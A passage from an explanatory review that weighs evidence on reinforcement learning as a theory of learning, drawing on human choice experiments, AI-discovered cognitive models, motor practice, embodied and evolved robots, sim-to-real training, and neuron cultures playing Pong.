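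Errors at high memory load are informative because working memory contributes least there, so they should mostly reflect the slow process. If that process were reinforcement learning, each "incorrect" would lower the value of the key, and people would go on avoiding past errors. All the mixtures of working memory and reinforcement learning that Collins tried predicted a clear gap between the two wrong keys even with six pictures. Turning off learning from errors in the slow part didn't help, because working memory still contributed enough to produce a gap. General carelessness didn't explain the pattern either, since enough noise to hide the gap would have made people much less accurate than they were, so something must have been pushing people back towards their mistakes.

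The best-fitting model replaces reinforcement learning with habit. Both start each key at 1/3, because one key in three is correct, and both move the number for the chosen key part of the way towards a target. In reinforcement learning the target is the outcome, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In the habit process the target is always 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two respond to an error as follows:

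- reinforcement learning: 0.33 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.33) = 0.30
- habit: 0.33 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.40

The error makes the key less attractive to the reinforcement learner and more attractive to the habit learner. Collins's models turn these numbers into choices with a rule that strongly favors the highest one. After this one error, the reinforcement learner would press the same key again 18% of the time and the habit learner 73%. The example also includes working memory, which is assumed to remember the error perfectly but to control 90% of choices with two pictures and 45% with six.

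| Chance of repeating the error | Two pictures | Six pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory with reinforcement learning | 2% | 10% |
| Working memory with habit | 7% | 40% |
| Random choice among three keys | 33% | 33% |

The models are hard to tell apart with two pictures, but they make opposite predictions with six. The actual effects are milder than in this example because the fitted habit process learns less from errors than from successes, and real working memory forgets. The model reproduced how the pattern of errors changed during learning, and it fitted best in all six datasets with reliable feedback.

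The seventh dataset addressed a likely objection, that people don't need slow learning when feedback is always accurate. The correct key produced positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time, depending on the block, so it helped to combine information from several trials. The model that combined working memory with habit again outperformed the other models.

### How habit imitates value learning

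Neither part of Collins's model could learn the task alone. Working memory holds too little and forgets too fast, except when there are very few pictures. The habit process strengthens whatever a person does, right or wrong, so by itself it never does better than chance. When the two are combined, working memory leads a person to press the correct key often enough for that to become a habit, and the habit remains after working memory has lost the answer.

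Collins simulated this with two options, one rewarded with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*. Working memory held only the last outcome of each option. When working memory controlled half of the choices, the habit process learned to prefer the better option, and the preference was stronger the better that option was, much as in a reinforcement learner. Someone who saw only the choices could easily fit a learning rate and conclude that the simulated agent had learned values. Most laboratory tasks offer two options, so they have only one possible error and can't reveal the difference that identified habit.

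Collins doesn't rule out reinforcement learning entirely. A model with all three processes fits worse once Collins penalises it for its extra parameters, but it can reproduce the errors, so value learning may still make a small contribution. Some untried version of reinforcement learning might also explain the errors. In other experiments, people's choices in a later test, when working memory can't help, are consistent with standard reinforcement learning. Collins suggests that the brain circuits behind the dopamine findings may support a more deliberate kind of learning than researchers assumed, or that they do learn values but contribute little in these tasks.

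Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as reinforcement learning. The working memory process in Collins's model learns from the difference between outcome and expectation, with a learning rate of 1 after a success, so it uses the same form of equation as reinforcement learning. Together, working memory and the slower process solve a reinforcement learning problem. The finding counts against a particular method, a slow process with unlimited capacity that averages outcomes into values. It counts less against DeepMind's model of the prefrontal cortex, whose fast learner keeps recent outcomes in its activity, a mechanism Botvinick and colleagues compare to working memory. The slow training in DeepMind's model takes place over many tasks, and Collins's blocks of a few minutes don't measure learning on that scale.

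### Models that an AI system wrote

Collins chose the candidate models by hand, whereas Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, had a language model write them. Their system repeatedly edits short programs that predict the next choice from past choices and rewards, and keeps the ones that predict best. It then simplifies the best programs while keeping their accuracy above a set level. The team, which was mostly from Google DeepMind and included Botvinick and Dabney, applied the system to five datasets from people, monkeys, fruit flies and two groups of rats.

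The most accurate programs predicted choices about as well as recurrent neural networks, which usually predict better than models that people can read. Nearly all the simplified programs still predicted better than the best hand-written model for the same data, and the simplest were shorter on a standard measure of complexity.

People chose repeatedly among four keys that gave 1 to 100 points. The programs at first seemed to use ordinary error-driven learning for the chosen key. When the team removed parts of the programs to see what mattered, they found that the programs could simply replace that key's old value with the latest reward, as working memory might. The values of the other three keys moved towards the average of recent rewards.

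The discovered model therefore predicts that a high reward two trials ago makes a person more likely to switch keys. Suppose a key gives 80 points and then 50. An ordinary learner still values the key more because of the 80. In the discovered model, the 50 has erased the 80 for that key, while the 80 has raised the average towards which the other keys drift. The team confirmed the prediction in the data, and also confirmed that after a long run on one key, a single press of another largely wipes out the tendency to go back.

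Agreement between Collins and the programs on human working memory is stronger evidence than either alone, because the tasks and methods differ. It isn't fully independent, since the language model was trained on psychological literature. Among the other species, the program for flies did use error-driven learning, with a learning rate that varied with experience. Modeling the rats' choices required several interacting learning systems in one task. In the other, the rats relied mainly on model-based values, since removing the model-free ones usually made little difference. Monkeys tracked the novelty of an option separately from its value. Similar-looking tasks may therefore call on different learning processes in different species, so a fit in one species is weak support for a general theory.

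### Practising a movement

People can hold "the elephant goes with the left key" in mind, but not the exact muscle commands for a good tennis serve. Motor skills improve over hundreds or thousands of attempts, and a person often can't say what changed. If slow learning from reward guides human behavior anywhere, it likely does so in motor skills.

Haith (2026), in *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning*, proposes that practice works like the policy-gradient methods used to train machines. A person's movement varies from one attempt to the next, and the theory describes how both the average command (μ) and its spread (σ) change. In the standard form of such a rule, after a command x with reward R, where b is the reward the learner expected:

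- μ changes in proportion to (R − b)(x − μ)/σ²
- σ changes in proportion to (R − b)((x − μ)² − σ²)/σ³

Suppose a player aims at an average of 10 degrees with a spread of 2 and hits 11, which works better than expected. The average moves up towards 11. The attempt was closer to the average than usual (1² is less than 2²), so the spread shrinks. If the player hits 15 and fails, the average moves away from 15 and the spread shrinks again. But an unexpected success at 15 would widen the spread, so the player would explore more.

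Haith fitted the theory to three published experiments. In one, people moved their wrists to steer a cursor quickly through a narrow arc without touching the sides. Over about 1,000 attempts, their paths became less variable and they succeeded more often, and the simulated learner improved in the same way. The learning rule is simpler than deep Q-learning and does not need to store a value for every possible movement.

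Editors and reviewers at the journal eLife called the evidence convincing, but noted that Haith doesn't clearly describe when the framework leads to predictions that other theories don't make. That limits how much the fits can show, because almost any theory of practice implies that movements become more accurate and less variable. A sharper test would use feedback that makes the policy-gradient rule predict something unusual, such as more variable movements after lucky successes far from the average.

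### What a good fit proves

Several mechanisms can produce the same choices. If someone presses a key, loses, and presses it again, they may learn little from losses, or they may have a habit of repeating themselves. In a two-option task, these explanations often fit the data equally well. Working memory can also look like reinforcement learning with a high learning rate. This matters when researchers compare fitted learning rates between patients and healthy people, or between children and adults. If the groups actually differ in memory, a lower learning rate would lead researchers to the wrong brain system.

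Ranking models by their fit doesn't solve this, because all the models being compared could be wrong. Collins's argument is strong because it rests on a pattern that one family of models predicts and another can't produce. Kasenberg and colleagues went further in one respect by deriving unexpected patterns from their programs and then looking for them, though in data from the same task. They stress that their programs are only hypotheses, and that the real test is whether they can predict the results of a different experiment or the effect of disrupting a particular brain region.

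Comparisons with brain scans have a similar problem. A network has thousands of features, and a weighted sum of them can track anything that varies with the game, such as the number of objects on the screen. Comparisons with untrained networks and simpler controls are therefore more informative than the correlations with brain activity themselves.

The tasks may also matter more than the models. Learning six picture–key pairs in a few minutes suits working memory, but it leaves out most of what makes learning hard in life, where rewards come late and situations rarely repeat exactly. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to those conditions, in which people learned routes to goals in a maze and in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They could see other objects on the way, one of which later became the goal. People often reached it by reusing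 part of an old route, and their response times suggested that they were drawing on a stored solution instead of planning on the spot.

The team explains this with a deep RL agent that prepares for goals it hasn't been given. While replaying its experience, the agent briefly simulates what it would have done to reach other objects nearby, and learns from the simulation. This model predicted people's routes and response times better than an established method that stores what an agent expects to encounter on each route. Deep RL was useful here because a small table of values could hardly address the question, and the response times tested the model in a way that choices alone would not.

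## Evidence from robots and simulated bodies

In the games and brain scans, people and programs acted by pressing keys, so it hardly mattered what body the player had. Embodiment is the thesis that intelligence depends on having a body and acting through it in a physical world. Its supporters think tasks like these leave out most of what intelligence is for. They argue that a good body does things physically that a controller would otherwise have to compute, that animals can learn some things only by acting, and that reasoning grew out of much older skills of perception and movement.

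### Bodies that do some of the computing

In the late 1980s the engineer Tad McGeer built machines that walked down a gentle slope without a motor or a computer. The standing leg tips forward over its foot like an upside-down pendulum, while the other leg swings through like an ordinary one. When the swinging foot lands, the legs swap roles. Each landing loses some energy, and the drop in height replaces it. A machine that steps too fast loses more energy at the next landing and slows down, so the walk corrects itself. Engineers call this passive dynamics. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes the first such walker with two legs and knees that was also free to tip sideways.

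In *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, the engineers Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) replaced the slope with small power sources. The program of their Cornell robot has 68 lines. When a switch under the front foot signals that landing is near, the program releases a spring in the rear ankle, which pushes the robot forward. A small motor then slowly rewinds the spring. Nothing in the program specifies the path of the legs, and the sensors supply only about 20 bits per step. The robot weighs 12.7 kg and uses 11 watts to walk at about 0.4 metres a second. Dividing power by weight and speed gives a standard measure of walking cost:

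11 / (12.7 × 9.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.2

The Cornell robot used about as much energy as a person does when walking, relative to weight and distance, while Honda's humanoid ASIMO needed roughly 15 times as much. But even at its best, only about 30% of the Cornell robot's launches succeeded. It could walk only forward, which suggests that a body that solves one problem efficiently may be useless for others.

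A second robot, built at MIT, combined passive dynamics with reinforcement learning. Its curved feet let it walk down a ramp with its ankles locked, but on a level floor it ran out of energy. The team therefore had it learn ankle movements, without using a simulator, and it walked well within minutes. Its program used an actor and a critic, both much simpler than deep networks. Collins and colleagues report that learning was extremely slow without the critic's value estimate. The robot's body made the problem simple enough to solve quickly by trial and error.

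A robot's behavior can depend on the position of its sensors as well as on its program. Rolf Pfeifer, who led an AI laboratory in Zurich, described small robots that gathered scattered foam blocks into heaps. Each robot had one sensor on its left and one on its right, and a single rule, which was to turn away from anything a sensor detected. A block straight ahead triggered neither sensor, so the robot pushed it along until another block at the side made it turn, leaving the two blocks together. With the same rule and a sensor pointing forward, the robot would have steered around every block, so the heap-building could not be explained by the program alone.

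### Learning by acting, and the older skills

Rodney Brooks, who founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, came to similar views by watching insects. In the 1980s, according to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, he noticed that insects had little brainpower but were far more capable than his robots. Most AI researchers then had robots build a symbolic description of the room and plan with it, but Brooks connected sensors directly to simple behaviors. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* gives the example of a robot that drives forward until it bumps into something, then turns and tries again. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks argued that conventional computers had shaped AI's models of thought, and that intelligence in living things is completely different.

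Since 1991 Brooks has distinguished two properties of robots that people often confuse. A situated robot responds to its current surroundings, not to an abstract description of them. An embodied robot has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. Brooks's example of a robot that is situated but only slightly embodied is one with a movable face that holds a conversation but never touches anything.

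In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for some hours each day in a striped cylinder. There, one kitten walked around, and its harness moved a basket carrying the other, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to judge depth normally, but the riding ones did not until they had spent some time moving freely. This suggests that the kittens had to learn how their own steps changed the view. The experiment is evidence against learning only by watching, but not against reinforcement learning, in which agents also learn from the results of their own actions.

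*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) makes the argument from evolution. Its 27 authors, including Botvinick and LeCun, quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick" that works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. They infer that most of the work in building general AI lies in matching the perception and movement of animals, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller. They therefore propose an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if observers can't tell its behavior from that of the real animal. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers could start with worms and flies and move on to fish, rodents and primates,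 using recordings of real animals as the standard.

The test is useful because it measures skills that Atari and Go leave out. The prediction about the order of progress has held up less well. Models like GPT-6 Astra learn unfamiliar games from a few moves and write search programs to solve them without having a body, even though no machine lives like a beaver. Supporters can reply that language models learned from text by people who had bodies, and so benefited from embodied learning. That is probably true, but it also means that a system can acquire much of this knowledge second-hand.

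Minai (2023), in the position paper *Deep Intelligence*, argues that intelligence belongs to the whole animal and not to its brain alone. He counts a spider weaving a web as intelligent, and says its body, senses and nervous system fit together because they evolved together. He mainly objects that deep learning trains generic networks that start out knowing almost nothing, while an animal learns with circuits that evolution has configured and development has refined. He also writes that learning uses up a deep network's capacity to learn, whereas an animal's early skills help it learn later ones. The loss of plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' networks supports his claim about deep networks. But Minai lists fast reinforcement learning among the ways animals learn, so he is objecting to the blank starting point rather than to reinforcement learning. Critics who have no interest in bodies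 make the same objection.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) includes a stronger claim by the neuroscientist Bing Brunton, who is helping to build a simulated fruit fly with a body and a nervous system. Brunton argues that the only systems everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, so we may need to build embodied systems to reach intelligence. But those systems also all breathe, grow and descend from other living things, so to find out whether the body matters, researchers have to vary the body and keep everything else the same.

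### Evolving bodies that learn by reward

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, did this in simulation. Each creature had a sphere for a head and up to ten cylinders for limbs, which allows about 10¹⁸ different bodies. A deep network controlled the joints, and PPO, the policy-gradient method behind many of the Atari agents, trained it. Evolution worked on the body only:

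1. The program created 576 random bodies and trained a separate network for each one over 5 million steps. The average reward at the end of training was the body's fitness.
2. It picked four creatures at random and chose the fittest as a parent.
3. It copied the parent's body with a mutation, such as an extra pair of limbs, a longer leg or a stiffer joint.
4. The child trained a new network from random weights, so it inherited no skill.
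5. The child joined the population and the oldest creature left it.

The team ran this on flat ground, on terrain with random hills, steps and rubble, and on the same terrain with a box to push to a target. Each run trained some 4,000 bodies over about ten generations.

Within ten generations, the average time the best creatures needed to reach a fixed level of reward had halved. In one lineage, the eighth generation scored twice as high as the first at the end of training and matched the first generation's final score in a fifth of the time. Because every network started from random weights, the improvement must have come from the body. Gupta and colleagues call this a morphological Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in the 1890s that behavior that ancestors had to learn can become easier to learn, or innate, in their descendants.

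The experiment selected creatures only for final reward, never directly for speed of learning. It probably favoured fast learners anyway, because each creature had only 5 million steps and one that learned slowly was likely to have a poor score by the end. The better bodies were also more stable and used less energy per unit of weight, much like the passive walkers. These traits went together with faster learning, but the experiment didn't vary them separately.

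To test whether harder terrain produces more adaptable bodies, the team took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new networks to control them on eight unfamiliar tasks, including climbing a slope, getting past obstacles and moving a ball. Bodies that had evolved with the box and the rough terrain beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight. Bodies from rough terrain without the box beat the flat-ground bodies on five of the six tasks that tested agility or balance, but did about the same on the two that involved moving objects. Both groups' advantage over the flat-ground bodies grew when training was cut from 5 million steps to 1 million, so the harder environments had produced bodies that made new skills easier to learn.

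*Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* included a control in which each new robot inherited its parent's controller but had a random body. The benefit of learning grew more slowly over the generations in these robots than in robots with evolved bodies. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018), a single agent adjusted its own body while it learned to move, and the new body also made its policy easier to learn.

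These results are the best experimental support for the idea that bodies contribute to intelligent behavior, and deep RL produced them. But evolution also required a lot of experience. Training 4,000 bodies for 5 million steps each took 20 billion steps, so the experience a descendant saved had already been used to select its ancestors. A body plan is also compact enough to pass through the genomic bottleneck, unlike a full list of the brain's connections.

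### From simulation to a real robot

Deep RL has become the standard way to teach legged robots to walk, and its defenders consider this their strongest evidence outside games. Training directly on the robot is rarely practical because a large robot that falls thousands of times will break, so engineers train the network in a physics simulator and then copy it to the robot.

Researchers usually randomise a simulator's physics so that the network doesn't learn to rely on the simulator's inaccuracies. In each episode the program changes the floor's friction, the robot's weight, the strength of its motors and the delay in its sensors, and it shoves the robot at random moments. A gait that works only at one exact friction fails in most episodes and earns little reward. A network with a memory can also work out the current conditions. For example, if a foot slides further than commanded, the floor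 is probably slippery. Wang's lever-pulling network showed the same kind of fast adaptation with fixed weights.

Graphics chips can run thousands of simulated robots at once. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia used this method to teach a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about twenty. With typical settings of 4,096 robots, 24 time steps each between updates, and 1,500 updates, a run contains 147 million time steps, or 34 days of walking at 50 time steps a second. Psychologists care about how much experience learning takes, and by that measure the method is still inefficient, since a foal walks within hours of birth. Simulation makes the experience much faster to collect.

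Recent results are much stronger than a steady walk:

- In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. It had a single camera and reached 95.8 km/h. A network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation sent commands straight to the motors.
- In 2025 a humanoid trained by Zhi Su and colleagues at Berkeley returned up to 106 table-tennis shots in a row against a person.
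- Later that year Younggyo Seo and colleagues trained humanoids to walk on rough ground and withstand shoves in 15 minutes on one graphics chip, then ran the networks on two kinds of real robot.

These are skills in the physical world, so they refute the claim that deep RL works only in games. But simulation gives the robots a fairly accurate copy of the world in which mistakes do no harm, which animals don't have. The table-tennis robot also had a separate planner that predicted the ball's flight and chose where the racket should meet it, and its training used recordings of human strokes.

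Many humanoid projects now use human movement in this way. The reward measures how closely the robot's joints follow those of a recorded person, and reinforcement learning finds, by trial and error, the motor commands that produce the same movement in a body with a different weight and different legs. Without the recording, engineers would have to write a reward for graceful movement, and robots often find ungraceful ways to earn such rewards.

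### Why hands and homes are harder

Walking is relatively easy to simulate because the important contacts are between a few hard feet and the ground. A hand folding a shirt touches soft material in many places, and small errors in the simulated contact change what happens next. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience with heavily randomised physics. The hand succeeded in 60% of attempts that needed 15 face turns and 20% of the hardest ones. A conventional program chose the turns, so the training was only for handling the cube.

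Brooks's argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* centers on touch. In an experiment he describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. When researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Many robotics companies train their robots on videos of people's hands, which record none of what those receptors detect. Brooks adds that speech recognition, image recognition and language models relied on ways of recording sound, images and words that engineers had refined for other purposes. Engineers have no comparable way of recording touch.

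The other problem is that small failure rates add up over long tasks. A robot that succeeds at each step of a chore 99% of the time completes 61 steps in a row only 54% of the time (0.99⁶¹). In a four-minute film released by the company Figure in January 2026, a humanoid robot took 61 actions to empty and refill a dishwasher without help. One successful run is little evidence of how often the robot would manage it. In a home, the kitchen is also different each time, nobody scores the robot's attempts, and a broken plate can't be reset.

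Most progress in handling objects has therefore come from imitation. An operator steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a network learns to predict the operator's movements, much as a language model predicts words. In 2025 Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, used this method, without any reward, to train wheeled robots to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in. The training data included about 400 hours of such chores from about 100 homes, along with other robot recordings and material from the internet.

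Reward becomes useful after imitation. A network that only imitates has seen few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, so a small slip can take it into situations that no operator demonstrated. Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) used reward to train robot arms on precise tasks such as assembling electronics, with a person stepping in when an arm went wrong. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on the real robot, the arms succeeded about twice as often on average as arms trained by imitation, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

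Physical Intelligence later added practice to its models' training. The robot attempted a job, and a second network learned to estimate how far each moment was from success. The company labeled actions as good if they brought the robot closer to success than expected, then trained the robot to produce actions with that label. On hard jobs such as making espresso, this roughly doubled the number of successes per hour. The labels serve the same purpose as the baseline in policy-gradient methods. As with language models, the robot learned most of what it knew by imitation, and training with rewards made it more reliable.

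### Brooks's position in 2026

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) writes that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also thinks that walking humanoids will stay too unsafe for people to be near them unless someone invents new kinds of mechanism. Today's humanoids balance by pumping energy into their legs with powerful motors, whereas human legs store energy in their tendons and come much closer to walking passively. A falling robot can strike someone with the energy from its motors. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight and, by his estimate, multiplies this energy by eight too.

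In the sentence he marks as the most important in the essay, he criticises current training methods for "ignoring or trying to zero out the embodiment of physical robots". He means that they neglect inertia and force and treat the robot as merely situated. This criticism fits training on video, which contains no forces. It fits training in simulation less well, because the simulator computes masses, inertias and contacts at every step, and a simulated robot whose network ignored them would fall over. Randomised physics partly supports the criticism, since it teaches a robot to cope with almost any friction or weight instead of exploiting its particular body.

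In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026, Brooks says that no laboratory has demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He calls many company films "humanoid theater", shot in homes with wide clear paths and nobody around. Physical Intelligence's robots did work in real, unfamiliar homes, but they rolled on wheels and couldn't have climbed a step. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but he also has more experience than most with robots in ordinary homes.

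In his latest essay, *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, from November 2026, Brooks is more generous to the methods themselves. He writes that neural networks and reinforcement learning have had "tremendous success after success", and compares them to steam power, which transformed the world for about two centuries before other technologies took over. He says nobody knows when these methods might be overtaken too, and recommends working on successors now.

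Only one of his objections is to reinforcement learning itself, which usually learns a policy that goes straight from current sensor readings to an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. This objection would rule out the simplest model-free policies, but not agents that have a memory or plan with a learned model. His other objections concern the data, the hands and the legs, and they would remain even if engineers replaced reward with another learning signal. Embodiment is a claim about where learning happens, in a body that acts on the world and feels the results, while reward is a claim about what drives the learning. The MIT walker and Gupta's evolved creatures needed both a body and a reward.

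## Evidence from living neurons and self-organising models

Most of the artificial learners described so far change their connections using a signal about the whole network's performance, such as a TD error or an episode's return. Some critics of deep RL think brains owe much of their speed and robustness to self-organisation, in which order arises from local interactions among parts, without a central controller or a global training signal. The most direct test is to grow a small network of real neurons, connect it to a task and see what it learns.

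### Order from local rules

Neurons separated and spread over a dish reconnect by themselves. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how their activity develops. At first the cells fire independently, and after some days bursts of activity begin to sweep across the culture. In one set of recordings, cascades of firing were small on day 4, small or very large on day 7, and of all sizes by day 16, with larger ones steadily rarer. The proposed explanation is that neurons first form weak connections, which strengthen until a few cells can set off the whole culture, and that the culture then loses some of these connections while inhibition comes into balance with excitation. Theorists associate the final state with efficient information processing. The bursts may partly reflect the lack of input in a dish, since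 a living brain constantly receives signals.

The best-known local learning rule, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. In its simplest form, the change is Δw = η × x × y, where x and y are the activity of the two neurons and η is a learning rate. Both activities are available at the connection itself, whereas backpropagation also needs information from elsewhere in the network. A local rule can therefore run all the time in every part of the network, and damage to one part doesn't stop the others from adjusting.

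However, Hebbian learning strengthens whatever activity occurs, right or wrong, much like the habit process in Collins's model of human choices. Local rules can produce skill only if something makes useful activity occur more often or last longer than useless activity.

*From reinforcement learning to agency* (Seifert, Sealander and colleagues, 2023) takes its examples of robustness from living bodies. When experimenters scrambled the faces of frog embryos, the eyes and jaws moved along unusual paths to the right places, and the resulting frogs were largely normal. A newt's kidney tubule is normally eight cells around, but when the cells are extremely large, a single cell wraps around itself to make a tube of the right width. Flatworms in a barium solution lose their heads and within two weeks grow new ones that tolerate barium, a substance they don't encounter in the wild. Collections of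 cells can evidently achieve the same result in different ways, whereas many Atari agents fail when a paddle changes color.

Seifert and colleagues would keep reinforcement learning and use its mathematics to describe how parts with simple goals combine into a whole with larger ones. When a rat presses a lever for food, cells in its paw touch the lever and cells in its gut digest the food, so no single cell experiences both events. The rat still learns the connection, but how it assigns credit among its parts is an open question in both biology and AI.

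### DishBrain

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected living neurons to a simplified version of Pong. Several of the researchers worked at Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company that develops the system. Each chip typically held between 800,000 and a million cells, either taken from the cortex of mouse embryos or grown from human stem cells.

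1. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball. The choice of electrode indicated its height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, indicated its distance.
2. A computer counted the firing in fixed "motor" areas of the chip. More firing in some areas moved the paddle up, and more in others moved it down.
3. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. This was the predictable feedback.
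4. When the paddle missed, the electrodes pulsed at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. The ball then restarted in a random direction.

The chip had no dopamine system, and nobody adjusted the connections between the cells. A theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the study, led the team to expect that the cultures would learn to avoid misses.

### Free energy and active inference

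Friston's free-energy principle states that a self-organising system that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were keeping its surprise low. Active inference applies this idea to perception and action:

1. The system has a model of what causes its sensations, although this may be implicit in its wiring.
2. The surprise of a sensation is −ln p, where p is its probability under the model. A sensation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6.
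3. Calculating p exactly means considering every possible cause, which is usually impractical. The system instead reduces its free energy, which is the surprise plus a penalty for wrong beliefs about the cause.
4. It can do this by changing its beliefs and its model to fit its sensations, or by acting so that its sensations fit the model.

Suppose the ball is equally likely to be above or below the paddle, and an electrode pulses 80% of the time when it is above and 20% of the time when it is below. A pulse has an overall probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 0.69. If the system still assigns equal probability to the two positions after the pulse, its free energy is the surprise plus a penalty of 0.22, or about 0.92. If it raises its belief in "above" to the correct value of 80%, the penalty disappears and the free energy falls to 0.69. To reduce it further, the system has to bring about sensations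 that its model makes more probable.

A culture can't learn to predict random pulses, so it can reduce the surprise they cause only by avoiding them, which in DishBrain means hitting the ball.

Critics often object that a creature that only avoided surprise would sit in a dark, silent room. Supporters answer that an animal's model includes an expectation of being fed, so the room becomes surprising as the animal gets hungry. But that expectation works much like a reward for food. The theory also shares a problem with the "reward is enough" hypothesis, since almost any behavior minimises free energy under some model. To test the theory, researchers have to specify the model, or at least one of its consequences, in advance. Kagan and colleagues did this by predicting that random stimulation would act as a punishment.

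### How much the cultures learned

Kagan and colleagues analyzed 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. Only the cultures that received feedback improved. The controls were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. The cultures of human neurons began worse than most of these controls but ended better than all of them.

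The team then varied the feedback in 486 more sessions. Cultures that received the usual stimulation improved, while those that received silence after a miss did not improve significantly. But the silent group did better than a group for which the ball kept bouncing after a miss. The team's explanation is that silence also leads to an unpredictable event, because the ball restarts in a random direction.

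The improvements were small. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* gives these approximate figures from the study:

| Measure | By chance | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per rally | 0.7–0.9 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Rallies with no hit | 50–55% | 48–50% |
| Long rallies (at least three hits) | 4–10% | 10–12% |

The task was also very simple. The player only had to move up when an "above" electrode pulsed and down when a "below" electrode pulsed, a rule that takes one line of code. The ball appears to move more slowly than the paddle, so a player that followed this rule might never miss. The long rallies in promotional videos are not typical.

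These results are some evidence that the cells learned, but weaker evidence for the free-energy principle. The feedback after hits and misses differed in voltage, pulse rate and duration as well as predictability. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the fast, regular pulses after a hit may stabilise connections and the random ones after a miss may disrupt them. This local rule doesn't require the culture to have a model of the game. A stricter test would vary only the predictability of the feedback. The cells' own firing also became more disordered after silence than after random stimulation, although silence is a perfectly regular signal. The team calls its findings supportive but not conclusive.

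The learning did not clearly last from one session to the next. The paper's title also claims sentience, which the paper defines as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, though most readers take the word to imply feeling. Thirty neuroscientists objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widespread negative reaction among scientists.

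### Seventy rallies against deep RL

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cultures with DQN, PPO and A2C, an actor-critic method. Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, also co-wrote the study. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each algorithm trained for 70. The team repeated this with 150 different random networks per algorithm.

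Both mouse and human cultures made more hits per rally than all three algorithms in the last 15 minutes. When the algorithms learned from images, the cultures' improvement had p-values below 0.00001, while the algorithms' p-values were between 0.23 and 0.40. A p-value measures how easily chance could produce a difference, not its size. The roughly 280 culture sessions came from only 24 cultures, so if the tests treated every session as independent, they overstated the evidence.

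The cultures' advantage was less clear on the other measures. When the algorithms received images, human cultures had significantly fewer rallies without a hit than PPO in the last 15 minutes, but not significantly fewer than DQN or A2C. When the algorithms received only the ball's position, A2C had more long rallies than the human cultures.

The algorithms' input may also have handicapped them. In one version, they received only the changes in the ball's and paddle's positions between frames. If the ball rises by two pixels while the paddle stays still, this input is the same whether the ball is above the paddle or below it. In another version, they received the ball's position but not the paddle's. The image version received the difference between two successive frames, in which a paddle that stays still cancels out. The cultures' electrodes, by contrast, signalled the ball's position relative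 to the paddle.

All three algorithms overtook the cultures, but only after tens of thousands of rallies. This doesn't refute the team's claim, which is only about sample efficiency. However, DQN, A2C and PPO are poor representatives of deep RL on this measure. BBF and EfficientZero were designed to learn from little play, and Khajehnejad and colleagues leave faster methods to future work. The cultures also had a head start, because their evolved cells had been wiring themselves together for between ten days and about eleven weeks before they played, while the algorithms started from random weights.

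The result is still interesting because the cultures learned something within minutes without backpropagation. Khajehnejad and colleagues also tested an active inference program, which learned faster than the deep RL algorithms but was very sensitive to its settings.

### Choosing which neurons to stimulate

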